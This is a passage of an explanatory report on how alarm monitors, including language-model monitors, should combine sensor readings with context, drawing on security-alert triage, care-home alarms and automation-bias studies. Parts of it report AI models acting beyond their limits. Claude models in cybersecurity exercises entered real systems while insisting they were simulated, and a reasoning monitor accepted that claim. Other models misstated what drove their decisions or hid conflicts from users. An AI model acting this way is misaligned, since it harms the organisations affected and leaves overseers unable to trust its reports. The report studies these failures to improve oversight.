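ChatGPT had some reason for doubt, since people often ask questions with false premises and the United States rarely captures foreign presidents. But the probability it assigned to such an event having happened since its training ended should have grown with time. Suppose such a raid has a 1 in 3,000 chance on any given day, or about once in eight years. Over the 460 days since that version's cutoff, the chance of at least one would be about 14%, even before counting the question itself as evidence. That is far too high for a flat denial, especially when a search takes seconds. In Pauker and Kassirer's terms, the case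 fell between the two thresholds, where the right response is another test. A monitor that receives a surprising input should therefore check it before accepting or rejecting it.

Newer training data would only partly solve the problem of outdated knowledge. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that four models sometimes gave an outdated fact even though they had also learned the newer one. Putting the date in the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61–81% of those cases, so a monitor's prompt should at least include the current date.

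More recent tests of chatbots had mixed results. In August 2026 the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ran tests using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models, both before and after it published its fact checks.

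These tests mainly measure whether chatbots accept false stories. A chatbot that denied everything surprising would do well on them but fail the Maduro test. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) reports the opposite error in a language model that was too sceptical of unusual but genuine events. In one case the model treated 29 February 2024 as a nonexistent date, which contributed to it wrongly judging a video fake.

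### Told that it was a simulation

ChatGPT's outdated information came from training, but an operator can also give a model false information in its instructions. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

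One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, wrote out its reasoning as it worked. In that reasoning, it clearly labelled new evidence as a sign of the real internet for only three of its actions, or about 1%. For 72% of its actions, it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and for the rest it didn't address the question. Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the same model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. An internal research model spent some time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It labelled 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while separate copies labelled 66% as real.

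Part of this gap is reasonable. The copies had not seen the instructions, and a good simulation would produce realistic output. Anthropic also asked the copies directly whether the evidence looked real, while the original model had to raise the question itself.

But the model could explain anything it saw as part of the simulation, just as Israeli analysts in 1973 could explain anything they saw as part of a military exercise. When Mythos 5 came across many genuine web domains, it described them in its reasoning as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Suppose the instructions justified 99.9% confidence that the internet was simulated, and each piece of evidence was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent pieces would then have raised the probability of a real connection to about 50%. The model's evidence wasn't fully independent, because one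 very good simulation could have produced all of it. But the model had hundreds of pieces, including a payment company's checkout page, which the designers of an exercise would have had little reason to build.

The instructions were probably not the only cause. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to a harmful step, adding signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless as well as biased, so its talk of a simulation may have partly served to justify finishing the task. A monitor that only judges alarms has no task to finish, so these figures may overstate how badly it would do.

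The model abandoned its planned route only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet. Until then, it had given one earlier statement more weight than a large amount of observation. Anthropic also stopped two of the transcripts at key points and asked whether the systems were real. A later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, acknowledged that they were about 65% of the time in one transcript and 79% in the other, compared with at most 22% for Mythos 5.

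### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested more directly whether language models update probabilities correctly when given evidence. They invented five worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. They gave each model the prior, the rules linking classes to results, and the results so far, then asked for the probability of each class and compared its answers with an exact calculation.

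After several experiments, each of the five models tested without step-by-step reasoning put on average over 30 percentage points less probability on the correct class than an exact Bayesian program did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer. In a harder version that required numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly but made up the simulation's results. When it could run code, it matched the exact program.

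An earlier paper, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), compared models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' rule more closely. But *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), which had models weigh evidence for a conviction, found only a moderate correlation between their answers and Bayesian ones, and the deviations persisted even when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), irrelevant evidence lowered a model's confidence, which is a reason not to give a monitor every available document.

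Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film's rating passing various marks, and checked whether the answers could all be true together. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were inconsistent in 10% of cases. When each question had its own conversation, almost every model broke each tested rule of probability in more than half of the cases. A monitor that opens a new conversation for every alarm might therefore rate two similar alarms so differently that only one passes a fixed alarm threshold.

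The good results also depended on the researchers supplying the prior and the likelihoods. A monitor in a hospital or an office network rarely receives either. It has to estimate how often an attack produces a given log entry, and if that estimate is bad, its conclusion can be wrong even when the arithmetic is perfect.

### When a document contradicts training

One such estimate is how far to trust a document that contradicts what the model learned in training. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) used 86 questions on psychology, economics and health that five recent models each answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote a document arguing for a wrong answer to each question.

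When the questions came with the false document, most of the five models' answers followed it. Across these questions and two older sets, only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two other models noted it more often in their private reasoning than in the answer the user would see.

A language model is often right to follow a document that contradicts its training, because training goes out of date. A model that relied less on its training would have done better on the morning of the Maduro raid. Failing to tell the user about the contradiction is harder to defend, because the user then has no reason to check.

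In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues put the documents into realistic requests, such as drafting a leaflet. The models flagged the least plausible claims nearly every time and the most plausible ones only about a quarter of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly found that models relied more on their training as the supplied text became less plausible. It also found that models kept using the text even when told to ignore it.

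Judging by plausibility suits a monitor badly, though it works well for ordinary errors. The monitor may dismiss a real event because it is rare and looks implausible, or accept a false excuse because it looks plausible, especially if somebody wrote the excuse to be convincing.

### Sorting security alerts

Companies are already using language models to sort alerts from the software that watches their networks. *CORTEX* (2025) describes security teams that often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites studies in which nearly 99% of alerts were false, although the figure in industry surveys is 40–45%.

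Language models have done well on some tests of this task, but their classifications could be much less reliable where real alerts are rare. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96, on a set where half the alerts were real. Claude caught all 50 real alerts but classified 4 of the 50 false ones as real, a false alarm rate of 8%. At that rate, if only 1% of alerts were real, about 11% of the alerts it classified as real would be. GPT-5 raised no false alarms, but 50 false alerts are too few to rule out a true rate of nearly 6%. On a second set with five real attacks, each model missed one.

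Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) set a harder and more realistic task in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and took 1,247 alerts from it, 225 of them from attacks. GPT-4.1 received one alert at a time and had to search the logs itself for context before dismissing the alert or passing it to an analyst. The researchers tried five common ways of organising this work. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%.

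Much of the trouble came from searches that found nothing. One method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Across the five methods, the model dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of them (18%) were attacks. Attacks made up the same share of all alerts, so an empty search was no evidence that an alert was false.

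Asking the model to review its own decisions made them less accurate. In one method, the model corrected 16 wrong decisions and changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones, usually without finding any new records.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that can dismiss an alert only with positive evidence that the activity is harmless, or after a thorough enough investigation. One copy of the model proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other methods, but nearly all of the extra alerts were real attacks.

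The improvement is large, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, and they changed several things at once, so the stricter standard for dismissal may explain only part of it. The alerts were also easy to sort by detection rule. Two rules, both about faulty web requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who forwarded every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts, without reading any context. Nobody could have known this beforehand, and on another network the same rules might fire constantly for innocent reasons. But in this sample the original readings were excellent, and the five common methods used reasoning to override them.

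### The right nurse at lunchtime

Context can also help decide who should receive an alarm. *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* (Nahid, Ahad and Inoue, 2025) tested this on lunchtime video recorded over seven days at a Japanese care home, with 28 residents and four nurses. Software tracked people's movements and looked for signs of a coming fall, such as a resident suddenly trying to stand. Fixed rules removed some alarms and delayed others. GPT-4 then judged whether each remaining alarm mattered and chose a nurse, based on the resident's care level and how far away and how busy each nurse was.

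The paper reports that the average nurse received 72.5% fewer alarms and that the false negative rate, normally the share of real events missed, fell from 79% to 2.3%. The 79% comes from a baseline that sent every alarm to all four nurses. That baseline can't miss an event it has detected, so the 79% must measure something other than missed events.

A "miss" in this study seems to mean that an alarm didn't go to the nurse whom the researchers had marked as correct. The paper's results table gives a score for each of four nurses and for a fifth category, alarms that nobody should receive. The baseline scores 25% for each nurse, as a random choice among them would, and zero for the fifth category. The average of those five scores is 20%, which leaves a miss rate of 80%, very close to the published 79%. The same calculation for the new system gives 2.6%, compared with the published 2.3%. The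 drop from 79% to 2.3% is evidence that the system chose nurses well, but it is almost no evidence about falls.

Most of the reduction in alarms probably has the same explanation. Sending each alarm to one nurse instead of four would cut the average load per nurse by 75% without suppressing any alarms. This could still be very useful to the nurses, but it is different from recognising which alarms are false.

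The rules that did suppress alarms need more scrutiny than they received in the trial. One rule discarded an alarm if the nurse was too far away to arrive before the resident stood up. The nurse's distance doesn't make a fall less likely, and a nurse who arrives too late to prevent a fall can still help the resident afterward. The researchers took the correct answers from moments when staff had alerted a nurse to a genuine problem, so if the system missed an event that staff also overlooked, it would not have counted as a miss. The system also worked from recordings, so no nurse responded to its alarms, unlike those from COMPOSER-LLM.

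### Context that outsiders can write

A language model can take context from emails, web pages, log entries and news reports, and people outside the organisation can write many of these. An attacker could use them to make a real threat look harmless, as Egypt did in 1973 when it passed off its preparations for war as exercises, and writing a paragraph is much easier than moving an army.

The likelihood ratio for a note attached to an alert depends on who could have written it. Suppose a note saying "planned maintenance" accompanies one in 20 harmless alerts. If attackers can't write such notes, and only one attack in 1,000 happens to coincide with one, the note divides the odds of an attack by 50. If attackers can write them and do so half the time, the note is ten times as common in attacks as in harmless activity, and it should raise suspicion. The wording is identical in both cases, so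 a monitor can't determine the right ratio from the text without information about who was able to write it.

Invented text can greatly change a model's forecast. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes a forecasting system that gave a 15% chance that Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025. After the researchers added five fabricated articles, the system raised its estimate to 95% and explicitly discounted the base rate in its reasoning. This change implies a likelihood ratio of about 108, or roughly 2.5 for each article if they were independent. But all five came from one source, so together they deserved no more weight than one article.

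Accepting articles only from approved publishers stopped the attack when the false articles came from obscure publishers, but made almost no difference when they carried a forged name from the approved list. A list of trusted sources therefore helps only if the monitor can verify where a text came from.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) showed four language models 975 news passages one at a time and found that they couldn't reliably tell from the text which were fabricated. Real news from after a model's training cutoff is as unfamiliar to it as invented news, and a forecaster that dropped every suspect passage would have lost at least a third of its genuine ones. When told that exactly one passage in a group of five was false, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. They could compare passages quite well, but in practice a monitor isn't told how many of its sources are false.

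Outside context can also come from the system being monitored. Anthropic tested whether its own monitors would have caught the incidents in its cybersecurity exercises. Its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the monitored model's claim that everything was simulated.

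## Ways to combine a reading with context

Engineers can't remove what a language model has learned about the world, but they can decide how any monitor may use context after a reading comes in. Five designs cover most of the options. To compare them, suppose that base rates and context put the prior odds of an event at 1 to 10,000, and that the sensors then give a reading with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The posterior odds are 1 to 10, or about a 9% chance that the event is real, which is below the alarm threshold of 20%.

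| Design | What context may do | What the operator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | Nothing, because people supply it | An alarm with its likelihood ratio of 1,000 |
| Single posterior | Raise or lower the one probability that the monitor uses | No alarm, because 9% is below 20% |
| Delay | Postpone the alarm or order another check | An alarm after a wait, unless the check clears it |
| Lower priority | Move the alarm down the list | An alarm marked as low priority |
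| Two estimates | Change one of the two numbers on the screen | Both the ratio of 1,000 and the 9% |

### Counting the same context twice

A monitor can report its reading alone, without adjusting it for the context available to it. The main advantage is that each piece of context then enters the calculation only once, when a person adds it.

Suppose the monitor has already included the context and reports odds of 1 to 10. An operator who thinks this figure comes from the sensors alone, and who knows how rare the event is, will apply the prior again:

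1/10 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000

The operator now puts the chance of a real event at 0.001% instead of 9%. The opposite mistake is just as bad. If an operator receives the likelihood ratio of 1,000 and assumes it already includes the context, they may read it as odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour and be 99.9% sure of an event that probably isn't happening.

Forensic scientists face the same problem. Gebharter and Sikorski (2026), in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, imagine a fingerprint examiner who narrowly favours a match, then learns that the DNA from the same weapon does not match the suspect. DNA analysis is generally more reliable, so taking it into account makes the examiner's answer more accurate and changes it to "no match". But it also makes the answer less useful to the court, because the fingerprint result now partly repeats the DNA result. The court hears two results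 in the suspect's favour and may acquit a guilty person.

The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* recommends that examiners rely only on information relevant to their own task. In the formal version that Gebharter and Sikorski discuss, an examiner testing hypothesis H with evidence E should use extra information I only if

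P(E | H, I) ≠ P(E | H) or P(E | not H, I) ≠ P(E | not H)

The information must change how probable the evidence would be even if we already knew whether the hypothesis was true. A smoke detector's maintenance log meets this condition, but the rarity of office fires does not, because it affects only how probable a fire is. A monitor that followed this rule would use context about its sensors and leave knowledge of the situation to people.

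Gebharter and Sikorski support the principle but find that this formula doesn't prevent all double counting. In the example of Holmes's burglar alarm, news of an earthquake passes the test because earthquakes set off burglar alarms. If the alarm company has already allowed for the earthquake, the chance of a burglary is about 0.3%. If Holmes then hears about the earthquake on the radio and allows for it again, his estimate falls to about 0.01%. The company therefore also has to tell him what it has included.

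### Can people do the combining?

The usual objection to leaving context to operators is that they lack the time to add it, and that many neglect base rates when they try. Nobody could add context in the few seconds before an earthquake alert.

Du, Huang and Yang (2019) tested the second point with 60 students in *Not all information is equal*. Each student kept a simulated swarm of drones level while an automated detector searched the drones' photographs for threats. The students could check the photographs themselves but could not steer while doing so. One group knew the detector's hit rate and how often it stayed silent when there was no threat, which describe the reading alone. Another group knew how often its alerts and its silences were right, which are posterior probabilities.

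When the less reliable of two detectors stayed silent, it was right 92% of the time. Students who knew this figure accepted the silence without checking in 84% of those cases, while students who knew only the rates for the reading did so in 38%. The two groups detected threats about equally well, but needless checking hurt the second group's steering. The second group's total score averaged 9.93 out of 15, compared with 10.97 for the first group.

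The experiment somewhat disadvantaged reporting the reading alone, because the researchers did not tell anyone the base rate, which a real monitor could display next to the reading. On the other hand, threats appeared in 30% of trials. When events are rarer, a detector's hit rate differs much more from the chance that its alarm is real, so confusing the two would do more harm.

Professionals also have trouble combining evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI had seen only the X-ray, so only the radiologists could take context into account. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history did, bringing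 their answers 4% closer to an expert panel's. The panel had also seen the history, so part of this gain may reflect agreement with the panel rather than better diagnosis.

In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. An operator who looks at the raw data as well as a monitor's output can likewise count the same reading twice, even if the monitor leaves out context. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's estimate with their own reading correctly.

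These results favour letting software calculate a single posterior. If its probabilities are right, acting on the posterior gives the lowest average loss that the information allows. But very different situations can produce the same posterior. Odds of 1 to 10 can come from a reading with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and prior odds of 1 to 10,000, or from a reading with a likelihood ratio of 1 and prior odds of 1 to 10. If the prior odds in the first case should have been 1 to 100, the event is about 91% likely. An operator who sees only "9%" has no reason to look for the mistake, and if 9% is below the alarm threshold, the operator gets no alert.

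### Delays and further checks

Doubtful context is safer to use if it can postpone an alarm but never cancel one. If a reading would raise the alarm on its own but context makes the event seem unlikely, the monitor waits or checks another sensor. Only a new reading can cancel the alarm. If none does before the time limit, the alarm sounds. A mistake about the context then delays the alarm but does not by itself cause a missed event.

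Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much harm it does. Let p be the posterior probability, C the cost of a needless response, D the extra damage that a delay causes in a real event, and r the share of false alarms that the check clears. If the check never clears a real event, waiting pays when

r × (1 − p) × C > p × D

In the example, p is 1 in 11. If the check rules out 80% of false alarms, waiting is better as long as the delay does less than eight times as much harm as a needless response. If context had put the prior odds at 1 to 100, the posterior odds would be 10 to 1, and waiting would be better only if the delay did less than 8% as much harm as a needless response. Context therefore affects how long to wait, a more modest role than deciding whether to raise the alarm.

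This design fails when there is no time to wait. An earthquake alert that arrives ten seconds late may be useless, so delaying it can have the same effect as suppressing it. An opponent who can fake the context can also delay an alarm for as long as the monitor waits. And because context can't cancel an alarm, staff still receive every false alarm that the extra check fails to clear.

### Lower-priority alarms

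A system can also sound or list every alarm but mark the doubtful ones as less urgent. Human-factors researchers have tested a similar idea, the likelihood alarm, which has several levels, such as "caution" and "warning", instead of only on and off.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, cite research suggesting that three-level alarms can reduce the errors people make with yes-or-no ones. Students running a simulated industrial plant also performed better with three-level alarms and trusted them more. But Du and colleagues describe a simulated sonar experiment in which showing the likelihood of a target did not make people better at telling targets from noise. In a simulated subway X-ray task, graded alarms helped when the software was less reliable but could worsen performance when it was highly reliable, apparently because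 they gave people an extra decision to make. That experiment had only six people at each level of reliability.

These experiments tested whether people can use a graded alarm. They did not test whether context is a good reason to lower the grade.

Lowering an alarm's priority also affects trust differently from suppressing it. Researchers distinguish compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on with other work when it is silent). Experiments with simulated drones broadly supported an early theory that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. With unreliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the operator's other tasks, presumably because people kept checking for themselves. Later experiments found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced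 only reliance.

On this evidence, a monitor that replaces some false alarms with a few misses might gain trust overall. But people lose trust in a monitor for missing events only if they find out about the misses. The students in Du and colleagues' study learned after every trial whether they had been right. In a control room, a suppressed alarm may leave no record, so operators may keep relying on a monitor that misses many events. If low-priority alarms are listed instead of suppressed, someone can later count how many were real.

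The main risk of lowering an alarm's priority is that nobody reads the list in time, which on a busy day can have the same effect as suppressing the alarm. In the Swedish hospitals, staff confirmed low-severity alarms much more slowly than urgent ones, and the gap grew with the total number of alarms.

An alarm's priority also has to reflect the possible harm. A monitor that ranked alarms by probability alone would put a certain but trivial problem above a stopped-heart alarm that has only a 5% chance of being real given the context.

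### Two estimates on one screen

A monitor can also show the sensor evidence next to the context-adjusted estimate, much as Cua proposed giving earthquake-warning users estimates with and without the Gutenberg-Richter law. In the example, the screen would show a likelihood ratio of 1,000, prior odds of 1 to 10,000 and a 9% chance of a real event. An operator with newer information could replace the prior odds without changing the sensor evidence. Showing the two separately also reduces the risk of counting the context twice.

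This works only if people keep paying attention to the evidence when the overall estimate contradicts it. People tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, which is known as automation bias. Tao tested this in *AI-nuclear integration*, using a simulated nuclear crisis with 113 people. Each person went through five confrontations between the United States and North Korea, with 105 seconds in each to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

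Two groups also saw what they believed was an AI's assessment, based entirely on the same indicators. In the final scenario, the indicators suggested little danger, but the assessment put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| What participants had seen | Share who launched in the final scenario |
|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| An AI adviser that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
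| An AI adviser that had made one obvious error | 9.1% |

These percentages match 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44, so a few people deciding differently would have changed them noticeably. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and a survey is very different from a real crisis. Tao also had no group with a human adviser, so people might have followed a human's bad advice just as often.

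Still, the experiment is a warning about putting two estimates side by side. The AI had no information that the participants lacked, and they could read the contradictory evidence themselves. Seeing one earlier failure seemed to remove the effect, which suggests that training should include examples of the monitor being wrong. But the final scenario tested only a mistaken AI, so people who had simply learned to ignore it would have done equally well, and they would have done badly if it had been right.

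Tao also ran the scenarios ten times per condition with each of two older language models, without an adviser and with the reliable one. With the adviser, launches in the final scenario rose from zero to four out of ten for GPT-4 and from zero to nine for GPT-3.5. In five of those nine runs, GPT-3.5 attributed its decision to the warning data and did not mention the adviser. A reader would have thought that a second system had independently classified the data as alarming. When one model is given another's estimate, their agreement is weak corroboration.

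Automation bias varies between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 young members of the public who had attended university. The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn's experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

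In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. In only the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. This suggests that some people can adjust their trust if the screen shows how well tested an estimate is.

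The public's higher rate may not have been entirely due to bias. They had identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so following a well-tested adviser could have been sensible. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably exaggerates the problem. The number of trials they analysed is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include many trials in which people already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

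Screen layout matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort. If an operator can accept the combined estimate with one click but must open three windows to see the sensor evidence, most of the benefit of providing both is likely to disappear.

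### A limit on context

Any design that lets context lower the probability of an event can also limit how far it may do so. Designers first choose a likelihood ratio so high that a reading of that strength should always raise the alarm. The lowest prior odds that the monitor may use are then

minimum prior odds = threshold odds / chosen likelihood ratio

Suppose the alarm threshold is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and the chosen ratio is 10,000. Context then can't push the prior odds below about 1 to 1 million. If the political situation, the time of year and a reassuring announcement together suggest odds of 1 to 100 million, the monitor uses 1 to 1 million instead. The limit has to apply to all the context combined. Otherwise, several pieces of reassuring context could each stay within the limit but together prevent an alarm, whatever the reading.

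A minimum of this kind follows from admitting that the context may be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an announced exercise is a cover story or that somebody has misread the situation, and that the event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in those cases. Those cases alone give a prior of 1 in 1 million, however safe things otherwise appear. If an opponent would attack only under cover of an exercise, the minimum should be higher.

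The number of false alarms is also limited. Each reading with a likelihood ratio of at least 10,000 is at least 10,000 times as probable in a real event as in a quiet period. Since the probabilities of all such readings in a real event can't add up to more than 1, their total probability in a quiet period can't exceed 1 in 10,000. A monitor that takes a new reading every minute would therefore raise at most about 53 such false alarms a year on average. Raising the minimum ratio to 1 million would reduce that to at most about one every two years, but context could then block much stronger evidence.

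When the context is accurate, nearly all the alarms that get through only because of this limit will be false. With true prior odds of 1 to 100 million, a reading with a ratio of 10,000 reflects a real event about once in 10,000 times. Fifty such alarms a year could contribute to alarm fatigue. As a compromise, the system could send these readings to a person for an immediate check and reserve the full response for readings that would have passed without the limit.

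The calculation also depends on accurate likelihood ratios. If designers overlook a fault that several sensors share, as in the Nevada earthquake example, false alarms can far exceed this limit. The sensors must also be able to reach the chosen ratio. The 99%-accurate sensor from the first examples never gives a ratio above 99, so a rule that protects only readings above 10,000 would never protect its alarms.

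A language model has no separate prior on which engineers could set a minimum, but they can let strong readings bypass the model, as COMPOSER-LLM does when a patient's risk score is high enough. The bypass has to come before any rule that can discard the reading. A minimum prior would not have kept the stall warning sounding on Air France 447, because the computers had already rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid.

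## How to test whether a monitor doubts its sensors by the right amount

A limit on context works only if the monitor weighs context as its designers intended. Engineers can check this by reading the formula if the monitor is one, but if it is a language model or another program that learned its weights from data, they have to give it test cases and examine its answers.

### Calibration plots and the Brier score

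Testers usually begin with a calibration plot. They group past alarms by the probability the monitor gave that each was real, then plot each group's average probability against the share that were real. If 20% of the alarms rated 20% were real, that group's point falls on the diagonal. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) calls this by far the most insightful way to assess calibration.

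A calibration plot that pools all cases can look perfect even if the monitor gives context too much weight. Suppose the monitor gives a group of alarms a 20% chance of being real, and half of them come from quiet situations and half from dangerous ones. If it overweights context, it rates the quiet cases too low and the dangerous ones too high, so 35% of the alarms from quiet situations might be real, but only 5% of those from dangerous ones. Overall, 20% are real, so the point falls on the diagonal. Testers can catch the error by drawing a separate plot for each kind of situation, though if real events are rare, each plot may contain only a handful of them.

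The Brier score condenses a monitor's accuracy into one number:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The true probabilities give the lowest score on average, which rewards honest forecasts (Hoessly, 2025, *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*). But the score also depends on how predictable the outcomes are. In Hoessly's simulations, a model whose predictions were all ten percentage points too high scored better on one group of patients (0.064) than a model with exactly the right probabilities scored on another group (0.168).

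When events are rare, missing all of them barely raises a monitor's Brier score, where 0 is perfect. If an event happens once in 10,000 cases, a monitor that always reports 0% scores 0.0001. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, compared two forecasts for an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. A forecast of zero scored slightly better than a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson recommended scores based on likelihood instead, which give a forecast of zero the worst possible score if the event ever happens.

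Jewson acknowledges that his argument appeals to intuition, and which forecast is more useful depends on the user's alarm threshold. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a user with a threshold of 1 in 2,000 should act. The forecast of 1 in 400 leads to that decision, and the forecast of zero doesn't. A user with a threshold of 1 in 500 shouldn't act, so the forecast of zero happens to give the right decision and the forecast of 1 in 400 causes a false alarm.

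### Counting what mistakes cost

A decision curve shows how useful a monitor is at each alarm threshold. It plots the net benefit, which for a threshold t is

net benefit = real events caught − false alarms × t / (1 − t)

Net benefit weights each false alarm by the threshold written as odds. At a threshold of 20%, the weight is a quarter, so four false alarms cancel out one caught event. A monitor is worth using at a given threshold only if its net benefit is higher than that of never raising an alarm, which is zero, and that of always raising one.

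In a million periods with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the 99%-accurate sensor from the earlier examples catches 99 events and raises 9,999 false alarms. Suppose a version that also uses context catches 95 and raises only 1,000 false alarms.

| Alarm threshold | Net benefit of the reading alone | Net benefit with context |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2,401 | −155 |
| 0.1% | 89 | 94 |
| 0.01% | 98 | 95 |

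At a 20% threshold, both versions are worse than having no monitor. Context helps at a threshold of 0.1% but does harm at 0.01%. The curves cross at about 0.04%, where missing an event counts as about 2,250 times as bad as a false alarm. Scoring with a single penalty, such as the five-to-one ratio in the heart-alarm contest, measures only one point on such a curve.

Calibration plots are still needed alongside decision curves, because a monitor can make good decisions at one threshold even when its probabilities are badly wrong. In this example, either version's advantage also depends on four events in a million periods, so a real comparison would need far more data.

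### Changing the context and the reading separately

If a monitor rates a real threat at 0.1%, it may have given context too much weight or the reading too little. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. When people revise their beliefs too little, Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, notes, their behaviour alone does not settle whether they overweighted the prior or underweighted the evidence. Shavit cites a formula from 1980, by Grether, that gives each its own weight. In logarithms it is

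log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Under Bayes' rule, a and b are both 1. A two-way test estimates them by changing one input at a time.

To find a, testers keep the reading the same and change the context. Suppose the example sensor fires, with a likelihood ratio of 99, first where the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and then where it is 1 in 100. The prior log-odds (in natural logarithms) are −9.2 and −4.6. The reading adds 4.6 in both cases, giving −4.6 and 0, or probabilities of 1% and 50%. If context changes only the prior, the monitor's log-odds should be about 4.6 higher in the second case than in the first.

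A rise of 7 means that a is about 1.5, so the monitor overweights context. If its estimate in the dangerous situation is the correct 50%, its estimate in the quiet one is 0.09% instead of 1%. A user with an alarm threshold of 0.1% would then get no alarm in the quiet situation, even though one was justified. A rise of only 2 would mean the monitor underweights context.

Testers find b by keeping the context the same and strengthening the reading. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also fires, the log-odds should rise by another 4.6. In the quiet situation, that raises the probability from 1% to about 50%.

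If a monitor can only raise an alarm or stay silent, testers can look for the weakest reading that raises the alarm in each situation. With a 20% threshold, that reading should have a likelihood ratio of about 25 in the dangerous situation and 2,500 in the quiet one. The monitor that overweights context would need a ratio of about 27,000 in the quiet situation. Two independent sensors firing together have a combined ratio of 9,801, which should be enough to raise the alarm there, but this monitor would stay silent.

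The expected change is 4.6 only if the context doesn't change what the reading means. In the burglar alarm example, news of an earthquake reduced the probability of a burglary from 8% to 0.3%, a fall of about 3.4 in log-odds, even though burglaries had not become rarer. Testers therefore have to work out the right change for each pair of cases. They should also include pairs that differ only in irrelevant details, where the answer should not change.

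Whatever weights the monitor uses, in every context there must be some reading its sensors can produce that raises the alarm. Testers can check this by combining the most reassuring information they can think of, then making the reading as alarming as the sensors allow. If the alarm never sounds, the context blocks it entirely, as low airspeed blocked the stall warning on Air France 447.

### How language models respond

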